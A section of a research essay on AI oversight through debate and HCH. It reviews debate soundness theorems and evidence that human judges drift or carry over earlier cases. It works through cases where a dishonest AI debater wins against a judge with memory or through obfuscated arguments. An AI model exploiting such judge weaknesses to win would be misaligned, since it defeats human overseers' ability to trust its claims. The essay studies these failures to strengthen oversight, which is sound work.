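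The players' experience depended on how well the work had been divided. In the discussion of *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, one participant recalled making the most progress when the notes contained a clear next step. For instance, one puzzle about prime numbers needed a fast test of whether a number is prime, which a player could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. In other cases the participant found a ten-page document that listed failed attempts but no next step, and a few times reading it took all ten minutes. Some players spent their turns tidying the notes for their successors. According to a second-hand account from another participant, players kept repeating each other's work until someone ignored the document and solved the whole puzzle in a single turn.

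The organisers presented the relay as an exploratory exercise to gauge how difficult this kind of collaboration is and to get ideas for later experiments. Players also worked in a line rather than a tree, so they could not delegate a subquestion and wait for the reply. Defenders add that Ought deliberately chose hard tests and expected a working system to have far more workers, as well as caching and automation. These are fair reasons not to count the relay as strong evidence against HCH, but optimists still have no demonstration in its favour.

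Ought had more success with a task that required no learning. In an experiment it reported in January 2020, participants judged short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each person saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. The group could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones, because the arguments for false claims contained steps that looked implausible on their own.

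In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano saw a good chance that people could learn to break tasks like designing Hessian-free optimisation into tiny pieces without becoming human transistors. He hoped for good demonstrations within one or two years. Two years later, someone asked whether any had appeared, and he said he thought they had not. He reported reasonable progress on physics questions, which he considered easier, but said progress was much slower than he had hoped.

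Language models can also replace humans who each work only briefly. The research group EleutherAI tested GPT-3, a model from 2020, on nested arithmetic expressions.

| Levels of nesting | Correct when solved in steps | Correct when answered directly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 15% |
| 2 | 39% | 4% |
| 3 | 17% | 2% |

Working in steps helped at every level, but errors accumulated because one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. If each step is right 95% of the time, all twenty steps in a chain are right only about 36% of the time. GPT-3 was far weaker than current models, so its error rates are mainly of historical interest. The test also involved no new concepts, which are central to the dispute about calculus.

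### The price of longer episodes

The simplest remedy is to give people more time. In ideal HCH, each copy of Hugh could take a year to learn calculus properly and then use it, without carrying anything over to another question. Each copy would have to learn calculus separately, but the ideal tree has unlimited labour.

Nobody will pay someone to study for a year, answer one question and leave, so a real person who has learned the subject will answer many questions and remember the earlier ones. Trainers also need many examples. As Yudkowsky understood the plan in his post for MIRI, Christiano limited the simulated people to a day for this reason.

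A long episode is also less controlled. The person's final answer may depend on the order in which they read things, on an argument that persuaded them in the second month, or on standards that have shifted since they began.

Designers could instead train a worker before the episode and treat the result as a new s₀. But whoever chose the training material would then have shaped every answer in the tree, and each newly discovered subject would require another s₀. The critic who discussed short-lived scientists with Christiano thought a week was long enough to absorb existing knowledge and add to it, but thirty minutes was not. A week, however, also gives the worker's state much more time to change.

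## Where do the debate theorems assume a fixed judge?

Theorists have been able to prove when an honest debater can win because a debate judge only has to give a verdict. Every proof models the judge as a mathematical object and relies on that object staying the same, though different proofs do so at different steps.

### Alternating moves and a program as judge

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. The debaters, Alice and Bob, have unlimited computing power. Alice wins if H returns 1, and Bob wins if it returns 0.

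If only Alice speaks, she can win when some statement x makes H(q, x) = 1. This covers the problems known as NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check, like a completed sudoku. If Bob may reply, Alice needs a statement that survives every possible reply. With more turns, she can win exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

where ∃ means "there is a statement such that" and ∀ means "for every statement". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They include finding the winner of a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play.

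The proof uses a textbook result that every PSPACE problem can take the form above. Working backwards from the end shows why the best play gives the right answer. H determines the winner of every completed debate. One turn earlier, the debater about to speak has a winning position if at least one available statement leads to a win, and a losing position otherwise. The same rule then applies to the positions one turn before those, and so on back to the start. If the starting position is a win for Alice, she can move to another winning position at each of her turns, whatever Bob does.

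The judge may have to do very little to settle a debate. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. She must also state how many lie in each half of the range. If the two figures add up to her total, at least one is wrong, and Bob points to it. They repeat this on the half he picks, and after about twenty halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

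The first step of the proof assumes a fixed judge. The proof works backwards from H's verdict on every possible debate, although almost none of these debates will take place. Each verdict must therefore depend only on the transcript, and the judge must later give the same verdict that the debaters assumed when they chose their moves. A program that tests for primes meets these conditions, but a person meets them only as the fixed judge J defined earlier.

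Irving and colleagues also considered a debate of 100 statements whose judge can follow only three at a time. In theory such a judge is still powerful, just as an amateur can judge a game of Go by checking each move against the rules and counting the final score. But the judge must assess every group of three statements the same way, whichever groups they have already read.

The halving method can check a long simulation if each step is determined by the one before, but not if the steps involve chance. A dishonest Alice could choose the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. Irving and colleagues left this problem open, but a theory of human judges had to solve it because people's answers also vary by chance.

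### Asking the same question many times

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced doubly-efficient debate, in which both the honest debater and the verifier have limited computing time. A set of instructions, M, takes T steps to answer a question x, and some of those steps query an oracle, O, that represents human judgment. The correct answer is by definition the one M would produce with access to O, written Mᴼ(x). For a question about a legal contract, that answer might be the result of a careful human review of every passage.

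In the simplest case, the oracle is deterministic. Alice writes out all the steps of M, Bob points to one that he says is wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. This takes at most one human judgment, even if M would have needed a million. (This version relies on cross-examination, a rule that lets the participants question separate copies of the debaters. Another version uses repeated halving instead.)

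Alice has to write down the human's answers before anyone asks the human. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that during training the debaters predict these answers from what they have learned about human judgment, while the verifier's queries go to real raters. The proof uses the same oracle O for the predicted answers and the raters' answers. An honest Alice is safe because the rater at the end gives exactly the answer she predicted.

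If the oracle's answers vary by chance, each question z has a probability of a yes, P[O(z) = 1]. Small errors in these probabilities could add up over T steps, so the theorem needs M to be K-Lipschitz. This means that for any other oracle O′,

|P[Mᴼ(x) = 1] − P[Mᴼ′(x) = 1]| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any question).

If every human answer became up to one percentage point more or less likely, the final answer's probability would change by less than K points. The protocol then repeats three steps for each step of M:

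1. Alice states the probability p̂ that the next result is a yes.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the numbers and drop any whole part. The result is a yes if what remains is at most p̂. One honest participant is enough to make the outcome properly random, so neither side can choose the noise.
3. Bob can stop the debate and challenge p̂. The verifier then asks the oracle the same question *r* times and compares the share of yes answers with p̂.

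The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob challenges her, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

The verifier needs on the order of K² answers. Errors can grow by a factor of K on the way to the final answer, so the verifier has to measure p̂ to within about 1/K. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so halving the error takes four times as many answers. In the written proof, the verifier needs about 20 million answers to a single question even when K = 1, because it has to detect an error of one-sixth of a percentage point. A proof only needs constants that work, and the computer-checked version uses different ones.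 But even measuring a probability to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes nearly 400 independent answers.

The assumption of a fixed judge matters most in the third step, where the proof uses a Chernoff bound, a formula for how far an average is likely to stray from the true probability. The formula requires all *r* answers to be independent draws with the same probability of a yes. That probability must also be the one Alice was trying to predict several steps earlier. The proof allows small errors in her prediction, but with K = 1 an honest Alice must be within about a twelfth of a percentage point.

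The answers can come from more than one person. In the caffeine example, a pool of raters supplies them, so the pool's overall tendency has to stay the same, and no rater may influence another.

Even when these conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens this gap but requires more answers from the same unchanged oracle.

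### Estimating where a mistake might be

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out her whole argument in enough detail for a person to check any step. Letting the debaters expand only the part they disagree about would be more efficient, but this runs into the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into parts so that everyone knows there is a mistake somewhere, but nobody can find it.

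Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can show with a quick test that the number is not prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. Alice divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range but cannot tell which.

Prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) does not require Bob to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into *q* subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. After *d* levels, a human judges the last subclaim. Alice's reward depends on how far off Bob was, and she gains only if she named the right direction. If one of the *q* subclaims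 is false and neither side knows which, Bob can give each a 1/*q* chance of being false. His estimate for the one Alice chooses will probably be off by only 1/*q*, so she gains very little.

The soundness proof shows that for any strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob whose probabilities she cannot, on average, tell apart from the correct answers. The proof starts with a Bob who treats all answers as equally likely, then adjusts his probabilities wherever Alice's strategy could exploit them. The number of adjustments needed does not depend on how hard the subclaims are, so Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice. Nobody could carry out this construction, because it uses the correct answers. It proves that a suitable Bob exists, but training has to find one.

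The proof of completeness has to show that an honest Alice can profit from a dishonest Bob. This step requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims cannot add up to a large error about the claim. In the corrected version of July 2026, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's probability for every subclaim is within ε of the truth, the chance of reaching the wrong conclusion is at most ρε. The stakes also rise by a factor of ρ at each level.

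For example, suppose ρ is 4, there is one level of subclaims, and the main claim is false. Alice says it is false, but Bob gives it a 40% chance of being true. The opening estimate counts for 1/16, the check that Bob's two sets of estimates agree counts for 1/4, and the human's verdict counts for 1. Bob's opening lie gains him 0.4 × 1/16 = 0.025 on average. If he then tells the truth about the subclaims, his estimates disagree by 0.4, and he loses 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1. If he distorts the subclaims to match his opening estimate, stability means he must be wrong about at least one of them by 10 percentage points or more. Alice chooses that one, and he loses at least 0.1 when the human judges it. Both losses are larger than the 0.025 he gained, so he would have done better to be honest.

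The correction of July 2026 changed what counts as a small error. The original definition used conditional probabilities, Bob's estimates for each subclaim given the results for the earlier ones, and counted an error as small only if it stayed below ε whatever those results were. Suppose ten witnesses are all telling the truth, and the conclusion follows if most of them are. If Bob gives each a 5% chance of being wrong, regardless of the others, the chance that most are wrong is about three in a million. But he could instead give a 95% chance that all ten are right and a 5% chance that all ten are wrong. The conclusion would then have a 5% chance of being wrong, even though each witness's overall chance is unchanged. The original definition would not treat this as a small error, because once the first witness turns out to be wrong, Bob is certain that the second is wrong too.

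The corrected definition uses the overall probability for each subclaim, so it covers errors that occur together. Alice now computes these probabilities and chooses the one furthest from the truth. The main guarantees still hold, but training can take more debates. The original theorem assumed that ρ was 1/2, but under the new definition ρ is at least 1 for any argument whose conclusion depends on its subclaims. An honest Alice can now count on a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), and training may take on the order of ρ^d debates to produce a useful signal.

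The human judges only the last subclaim, but the proof uses O at every level. O's answers define which claims at the bottom are true, and combining them defines the truth of every claim above. In the proof, the correct answer to a subclaim depends on the subclaim and the original question, not on how the debate reached it. The rules require Alice, in the last round, to state the relevant part of her proof without seeing the rest of the debate, so that she cannot tailor it to what has happened. No rule limits the human's memory in this way, because O has no memory.

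### Sampling from the evidence

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Alice states whether each subclaim is true or false. A one-step aggregator, a rule that all parties accept in advance, turns these answers into an answer to the main claim. The rule might require that all the subclaims be true, or that most of them be. Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive to small mistakes, and if he is right, Alice loses. If he doesn't object, he picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues there.

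Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says 66 of them are correct and support it. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding a mistake. But if Alice says only 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake could overturn it, and Bob's chance of finding that mistake may be as low as 1 in 50.

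Fractional block sensitivity extends this reasoning to any aggregator. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing all of Alice's answers in the set would change the conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1, while keeping the total over all subclaims as small as possible. This smallest total is the fractional block sensitivity, and ρ is the highest value the protocol allows. In the example with 66 supporting papers, Bob gives each a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, each needs a weight of 1, and the total is 50. An argument has fractional block sensitivity of at most ρ exactly when it is ρ-stable in the corrected sense.

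The soundness proof starts from the case where Alice's conclusion is wrong. Her wrong answers must then form a sensitive block, since correcting all of them would change the conclusion. If Bob picks subclaims in proportion to their weights, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one of her wrong answers. Alice must then defend a false claim at the next level, where the same reasoning applies. After *d* levels, the chance of catching her is at least 1/ρ^d, and running the protocol on the order of ρ^d log n times makes her very unlikely to escape. With ρ = 4 and three levels, one run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching her, and 293 runs have at least a 99% chance. By comparison, if every claim had 99 subclaims, checking every claim at the bottom level would take 970,299 judgments.

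Prover-estimator debate is sound on average over many questions, and only if Bob has adapted to Alice's strategy. Li and colleagues prove their result for each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Alice still has to know the answers to her subclaims and divide the problem so that ρ stays low.

The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better if it can access human judgment only by querying a black box. If a method of checking the debate makes too few queries, there is a sensitive block of bottom-level questions that it is unlikely to query. A second oracle could give the opposite answers on this block and the same answers everywhere else. The correct conclusion would then be different, but the method could not detect this without querying the block. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a protocol needs at least 0.8 ×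 ρ^d queries to be right 90% of the time, or 52 queries in the example with ρ = 4 and three levels.

Both proofs treat human judgment as a complete table of answers that exists before anyone asks a question. The soundness proof uses the same table in all 293 runs, and the lower bound compares two tables that differ only on one block. A judge with memory has no such table, so neither the soundness guarantee nor the lower bound applies.

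### Reading only a few bits

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the debate together, that the verifier must inspect to decide correctly. Their main theorem shows that about log n bits are enough for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with added advice that can depend on the input's length but not its content.

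The proof represents the verifier's reasoning as a circuit of *m* logic gates. After the debate, Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one whose output does not follow from its inputs. The verifier reads Bob's pointer, which is log₂ m bits long, and three more bits for that gate's output and two inputs. For a circuit of a million gates, the verifier reads 23 bits.

The paper says that an input of a million bits requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is. But that is the minimum for any problem whose answer depends on the whole input, and the number grows with the complexity of the checking. If the verifier's circuit had n² gates, the paper's formula would give 43 queries, which is still a tiny part of the debate.

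This theorem assumes more about the judge than the others do. The verifier has to be a fixed function with a publicly known circuit, because Alice must write down the output of every gate. Nobody has such a circuit for a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list human value judgments and verifiers with hidden workings among their open problems. So far, their result limits how many bits a known procedure has to read, not how much time a person has to spend.

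### Four uses of a fixed judge

The theorems assume that the judge never changes, and they use this assumption for four purposes. For each one, a weaker assumption could in principle be enough.

- It defines the correct answer. All the theorems promise that honesty wins, and wherever human judgment comes in, an honest answer is one that agrees with H or O. If the judge's standards differ between morning and evening, a claim may be true by one and false by the other. Designers could choose one state of the judge as the reference, as HCH does with s₀, and define the truth by that.
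- It lets debaters predict the judge. Alice and Bob choose their moves before the verdict, and in doubly-efficient debate Alice may have to predict thousands of human answers. A changing judge would also serve this purpose if the honest debater always knew the judge's current state.
- It makes repeated answers comparable. The K-Lipschitz theorem needs many independent answers to one question, and the protocol of Li and colleagues needs many runs with the same oracle. A large pool of people could supply the independent answers if its overall tendencies stayed the same.
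- It gives each subclaim a single truth value, however the debate reached it. The 2018 theorem does not need this, because its judge reads the whole debate and the path is part of the question. The later protocols save human time by showing the judge only the last step, so they need the verdict on that step to be the same whatever came before it. A judge could remember the earlier steps without harm if the memory did not affect the verdict.

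## How much do people's judgments depend on earlier cases?

Most of the evidence on whether memory changes a judge's verdicts comes from courts, banks, baseball and people who label data for AI systems, rather than from AI debate. Where researchers could isolate the effect of the previous case, it usually changed the probability of a given verdict in the next case by a few percentage points. The effect was larger in close cases and smaller when people had a reason to be careful.

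### Judges, loan officers and umpires

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied three groups of professionals who make yes-or-no decisions one after another. They estimated

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁Yₜ₋₁ + controls,

where Yₜ is 1 if the person says yes to case *t* and 0 if they say no. If cases arrive in random order and the person carries nothing over, β₁ is zero. It was negative in all three groups, so a yes made another yes less likely.

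| Who decides | Drop in the chance of a yes after a yes | Where the drop was larger |
|---|---|---|
| US asylum judges | 0.5 points | 3.3 points, for judges without extreme grant rates hearing two cases of the same type on one day |
| Indian loan officers on flat pay | 8 points | 23 points, for officers with moderate approval rates |
| Baseball umpires calling strikes | 0.9 points | 1.5 points, when the two calls came on consecutive pitches |

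A real pattern in the cases could produce the same result. If strong and weak asylum claims happened to alternate, a fixed judge's decisions would alternate too. This is unlikely in US immigration courts, because each court assigns cases to its judges at random and the judges hear them in the order they arrive. A surge of refugees from one war would put similar cases next to each other, which would make decisions repeat and hide the effect. Chen and colleagues also controlled for how often other judges in the same court had recently granted asylum.

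In the loan officers' experiment, researchers shuffled the files. For the umpires, a tracking system recorded where each pitch crossed home plate, so Chen and colleagues could compare calls on pitches in the same place. Pitchers tended to throw slightly more strikes after a called strike, which again would have hidden the effect.

The asylum sample covers 150,357 decisions by 357 judges, who granted asylum in 29% of cases. In the most affected group of cases, the chance of a grant was 5.5 percentage points lower after two grants in a row than after two denials. Chen and colleagues estimate that 1.6% of the decisions in this group would have gone the other way without carry-over from earlier decisions. The effect also appeared from one day to the next, at about half the size, though the difference in size could be due to chance.

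Careful work reduced carry-over from one case to the next. Each loan officer judged six files in a session. Some earned 20 rupees for every loan they approved. Others earned 50 rupees for approving a good loan and lost 100 for approving a bad one. Among moderate officers on the first scheme, carry-over reversed about 9% of decisions, and approval of the next loan was 23 percentage points less likely after an approval. On the second scheme, that drop was 5 points among moderate officers and statistically indistinguishable from zero across all officers. More experienced judges and loan officers showed less carry-over, as did loan officers who spent longer on a file.

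A weakness of the loan experiment is that most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so an officer who worked this out would have been right to expect a bad loan after several good ones. But nobody told the officers this, and the effect was weakest among those with the most to gain from noticing it.

Earlier calls influenced umpires ten to fifteen times as much on pitches near the edge of the strike zone as on obvious ones. Similarly, the effect of earlier cases on a debate's judge may depend on the small question that ends the debate. They might affect a judgment about whether a study's methods are clearly flawed, but should hardly affect one about which version of a library a system runs.

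Chen and colleagues think the most likely cause is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a streak is due to end. The main alternative is a contrast effect, in which an average case looks weak after a strong one. For instance, speed daters are more likely to reject someone they meet just after a very attractive person. The asylum and loan decisions depended on the previous verdict but not on how strong the previous case was, which favours the gambler's fallacy without ruling out contrast. Under either explanation, the direction of the bias depends on the previous case. The biases partly cancel across many judges who saw different previous cases, but add up if every judge sees the same cases in the same order.

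### The hungry judges

In 2011, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported a far larger and far better-known effect. In their data, Israeli parole boards ruled favourably in about 65% of cases at the start of a session and in almost none by the end, and the rate recovered after a food break. If hunger or fatigue caused this, it would push every judge the same way, and averaging over judges would not remove it.

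Critics have offered other explanations. The judges may have influenced the order of the cases, so that harder ones came at particular points. Glöckner (2023), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used simulations to show that the original analysis overestimates the effect. Favourable rulings take longer than rejections, so if judges avoid starting a long case just before a break, the last cases in a session will mostly be quick rejections, even if nobody is tired. *Impossibly Hungry Judges*, an article in Nautilus, argues that the drop is too large for any psychological mechanism to have caused it. Chatziathanasiou, in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, also doubts the effect, and objects to legal scholars who cite it as a reason to bring AI into courts.

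The fall from 65% to nearly zero is not a usable estimate of how a day's work affects a judge's decisions, but fatigue may still have a smaller effect. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* studied credit officers at a bank where an electronic system, rather than the officers, set the order of cases. This deals with the first objection, and the researchers argue that the second does not apply either.

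Evidence from data labelling can mislead in a similar way. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) compared the labels that several people gave the same tweets at different times. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.98 (1 is perfect) when they labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, and 0.33 lower when they were more than a day apart. Drift could explain the drop, but so could academic deadlines, which were pressing on the annotators during the later batches, where the long gaps were concentrated.

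### Pulled towards the last answer

In laboratory studies of perception, the previous case often has the opposite effect, and people report that what they see now is more like what they just saw than it really is. Psychologists call this serial dependence. *Investigating the effect of response autocorrelation on n-back analyses of serial dependence* compares it to taking a weighted average of past and present. The worker's boiler estimate moved towards her roof estimate in much the same way. The effect is subtle, but *The functional role of serial dependence* lists studies that found it in judgments of number, facial expression, attractiveness, body size and confidence.

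Gallagher and Benton (2024), in *Characterizing serial dependence as an attraction to prior response*, asked people to report the orientations of a series of patterns. To separate the influences of the previous pattern and the person's previous answer, which usually coincide, they chose each new orientation to lie between the two. Reports moved towards the previous answer and away from the previous pattern. One earlier case can therefore bias a judgment in two opposite directions, and a small overall effect may hide two larger ones.

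*Perceptual decisions are biased toward relevant prior choices* notes that the pull can help when the world changes slowly but adds error when successive items are unrelated, as separate debates often are. The strength of the pull also varies from person to person. *Individual difference in serial dependence results from opposite influences of perceptual choices* attributes this variation to opposing effects of what people decided and how they physically responded.

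These experiments mostly show people simple images seconds apart, so they are weak evidence about how people judge arguments. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (Troop and Lagnado, 2025) provides more relevant evidence. Across five studies, 1,023 people decided pairs of life-or-death legal cases, one with an outcome people usually approve of and one with an outcome they usually reject. The order changed decisions in both civil and criminal cases, though not equally in both directions, and group discussion did not remove the effect.

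### Asking the same person twice

Another way to look for state is to have people judge the same item twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues (2023) asked 16 crowdworkers to label 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. The four tasks included spotting offensive language and judging whether one sentence follows from another. People gave the same label 74% of the time. The rate ranged from 69% for judging sentiment to 81% for the easiest task. The researchers chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so ordinary texts would probably produce more consistent labels. Fewer than 0.07% of the papers in the field's main archive report this kind of check.

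This does not show that the workers had changed, because a fixed but noisy judge who gives one of two answers 85% of the time will also agree with themselves on about 74% of repeats (0.85² + 0.15²). Two older studies that Abercrombie and colleagues describe are stronger evidence for state. Consistency fell as the gap between the two labels grew, from minutes to days in one study and from a week to a month in the other, whereas noise alone would produce the same consistency at every interval. Either people remembered their first answers when the gap was short, or their standards had changed when it was long, and both count as state.

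Preferences between AI responses, which developers use to train models, are no more consistent. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of responses to their own questions and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers tested their models only on the strong preferences, which is sensible for a benchmark, but a debate judge also has to decide close cases.

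Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found extreme cases of inconsistency in existing training data, including one person who rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In a second dataset, on harmful requests, the less consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Age, politics and other traits did not predict who would be inconsistent, so screening people by these traits would not solve the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency tends towards permissive ratings, but they compared different people and did not show anyone becoming more permissive. Part of the link may also arise because someone who rates nearly everything as very harmful has little room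 to be inconsistent.

Some tasks produce much steadier judgments. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were, and every repeated rating fell within one point of the original on a five-point scale. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single expert analysed the grammar of medieval Latin documents and agreed with earlier decisions more than 99% of the time after weeks or months. The phrases were formulaic and the rules well defined, and the paper treats the figure as an upper limit. Steadiness can also vary within a task. In Shvets's *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment did in the story. Months later, the expert put the boundaries in much the same places but changed many labels. The new sequence of labels was similar to the old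 one but started one step earlier or later.

### Standards that change with the work

People who label data for weeks also change how they do it, and may get better at it. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar et al., 2026), 25 people looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 texts, then about 174 others over two weeks, then the first 30 again. They kept only 65% of their original technique labels. The total number of labels barely changed, but the technique called "labelling" became 46% more common and "liking" 25% less common, whereas noise should move labels in both directions about equally. The annotators came to prefer specific categories over vague ones. By the end they worked faster and felt more confident, although they rated the workload about a fifth higher. Psychologists and communication experts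 were more consistent than the adolescents, parents and teachers.

Markiewicz and colleagues interpret the shift as learning, partly because AI models did slightly better when they learned from the second set of labels. But the researchers scored the models against labels that the same annotators had produced in the middle of the project. If the annotators' standards had shifted early on and then stayed the same, the later labels would match those better whether or not they were more correct. The study also had no comparison group that took a break instead of labelling. And nobody was trying to persuade these annotators, whereas a debate judge listens to AI systems that are rewarded for persuading the judge.

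People's standards can also change within a single session. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners grade a language model's attempts to extract names from tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but worked out those criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

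In that example the standard moved towards what the system was already doing. If graders generally respond this way, their changes will not cancel out, because they are all looking at the same system. One of the two participants also mentioned twice that they had given a failing grade to an output they did not think was bad, to be consistent with their earlier grades. In a repeat test, this consistency would have counted as reliability, even though the earlier grades determined the later ones.

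The study was small and had no control group, so it cannot show how large criteria drift is or how much careful instructions would reduce it. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria, because new outputs keep raising new questions, as new cases do in court. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) describes a similar pattern and raises the question of whether evaluators had changed their standards or were just reacting to the particular outputs in front of them. Researchers could test this by showing two groups different outputs, then having both grade the same ones.

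## Which steps of the debate proofs fail when the judge has a memory?

A judge with a memory breaks some of the debate guarantees and leaves others almost intact, depending on whether the debaters can determine the judge's state and whether that state carries over from one verdict to the next. None of the debate papers works through these cases, so the examples in this section are original analysis with invented figures, except for results with a cited source.

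### Memory inside a single debate

Take a judge who reads a debate one statement at a time and changes as she reads. She starts in state s₀, and each statement x moves her from state s to a new state u(s, x). After the last statement she gives a verdict, v, which depends on the question and her final state. For a debate of three statements, the verdict is

H′(q, x₁, x₂, x₃) = v(q, u(u(u(s₀, x₁), x₂), x₃)).

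Anyone who knows s₀, u and v can calculate this verdict from the question and the transcript, so H′ is a fixed judge even though the person behind it changes her mind during the debate. The game-tree proof of Irving and colleagues applies to H′ as it did to H, because it requires only a definite verdict on every completed debate. H′ must also run in polynomial time, so each update must be quick to compute and the state must stay reasonably small, which rules out a state that doubles in size with every statement.

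Including the judge's memory in the circuit adds very little to what the verifier must read. In the 2026 result of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a verifier whose circuit has a million gates reads 23 bits. If updating the memory takes another 10,000 gates for each of 100 statements, the circuit doubles in size and the verifier reads 24 bits. Alice would write out how the memory changes after each statement, and Bob would point to an update she got wrong. This could work if the judge is a program with a published update rule, but not if the judge is a person.

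The proof still identifies a winner, but the winner may not have the right answer. Suppose the judge starts undecided, at 50%, and each statement moves her belief halfway towards the speaker's side. If Alice speaks first, the judge's belief in Alice's answer rises to 75% and then falls to 37.5% after Bob replies, so Bob wins. If Bob speaks first, it falls to 25% and then rises to 62.5%, so Alice wins. Working backwards through the game tree shows that, with this judge, the last speaker wins whatever the question. This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that a suitable judge exists for each PSPACE problem. Designers can choose a suitable program as the judge, but they can't choose how a human judge's memory works.

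Irving and colleagues knew that a judge might behave like this. They wrote that debate is not working if every new statement still swings the judge's view at the end, and suggested checking by asking for the judge's opinion at several points. One of their remedies for an unfair advantage from speaking first or second is to hold the debate twice, with the order reversed the second time. This removes the advantage only if both debates start from s₀. In the example, two fresh judges would finish at 37.5% and 62.5%, which cancel out. But one judge who heard both debates in a row would start the second at 37.5% and finish at 59%, in favour of Alice, who spoke last.

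A judge can remember earlier evidence without its order affecting the final judgment. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model a judge who starts with a probability for every possible state of the world and updates correctly as the debaters reveal facts. This judge's beliefs change throughout the debate, but the same facts lead to the same final belief in any order. The second speaker still has an advantage, because they can choose which fact to reveal after seeing the first speaker's choice. If the debate is long enough for either debater to reveal every relevant fact alone, the true answer wins. The experiments on the order of legal cases suggest that people resemble this judge imperfectly.

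### When one subclaim can get two verdicts

Recursive debate is more fragile. The judge sees only the last subclaim, and the aggregator, the agreed rule for combining subclaims, works only if each subclaim has a single truth value.

Suppose a study is reliable if its sample and its measurements are both adequate. Alice says the study is reliable, so under the protocol of Li and colleagues she must also say that both are adequate. Bob picks one of the two at random, and the judge decides whether Alice is right about it. Suppose also that the judge has already seen the sample, either in an earlier run or by reading Alice's full list of subclaims, and that this affects her verdict on the measurements. The table shows how this could go wrong for two studies.

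| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sample adequate? | yes | yes |
| Are the measurements adequate, according to a fresh judge? | yes | no |
| Are they adequate, according to a judge who has seen the sample? | no | yes |
| Is the study reliable, by the fresh verdicts? | yes | no |
| Guarantee with a fixed judge | Alice always wins | Alice loses at least half the time |
| Result with this judge | Alice loses half the time | Alice always wins |

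Completeness fails in Study A because an honest Alice can lose, and soundness fails in Study B because a dishonest Alice cannot lose. Real people's earlier answers can affect their later ones in either direction. Asylum judges tended to alternate their decisions, as in Study A, while people in perception experiments moved towards their last answer, as in Study B.

Alice cannot avoid the problem with Study A by predicting the verdict. If she says the measurements are inadequate, the aggregator concludes the study is unreliable. This contradicts her opening claim, so she loses immediately.

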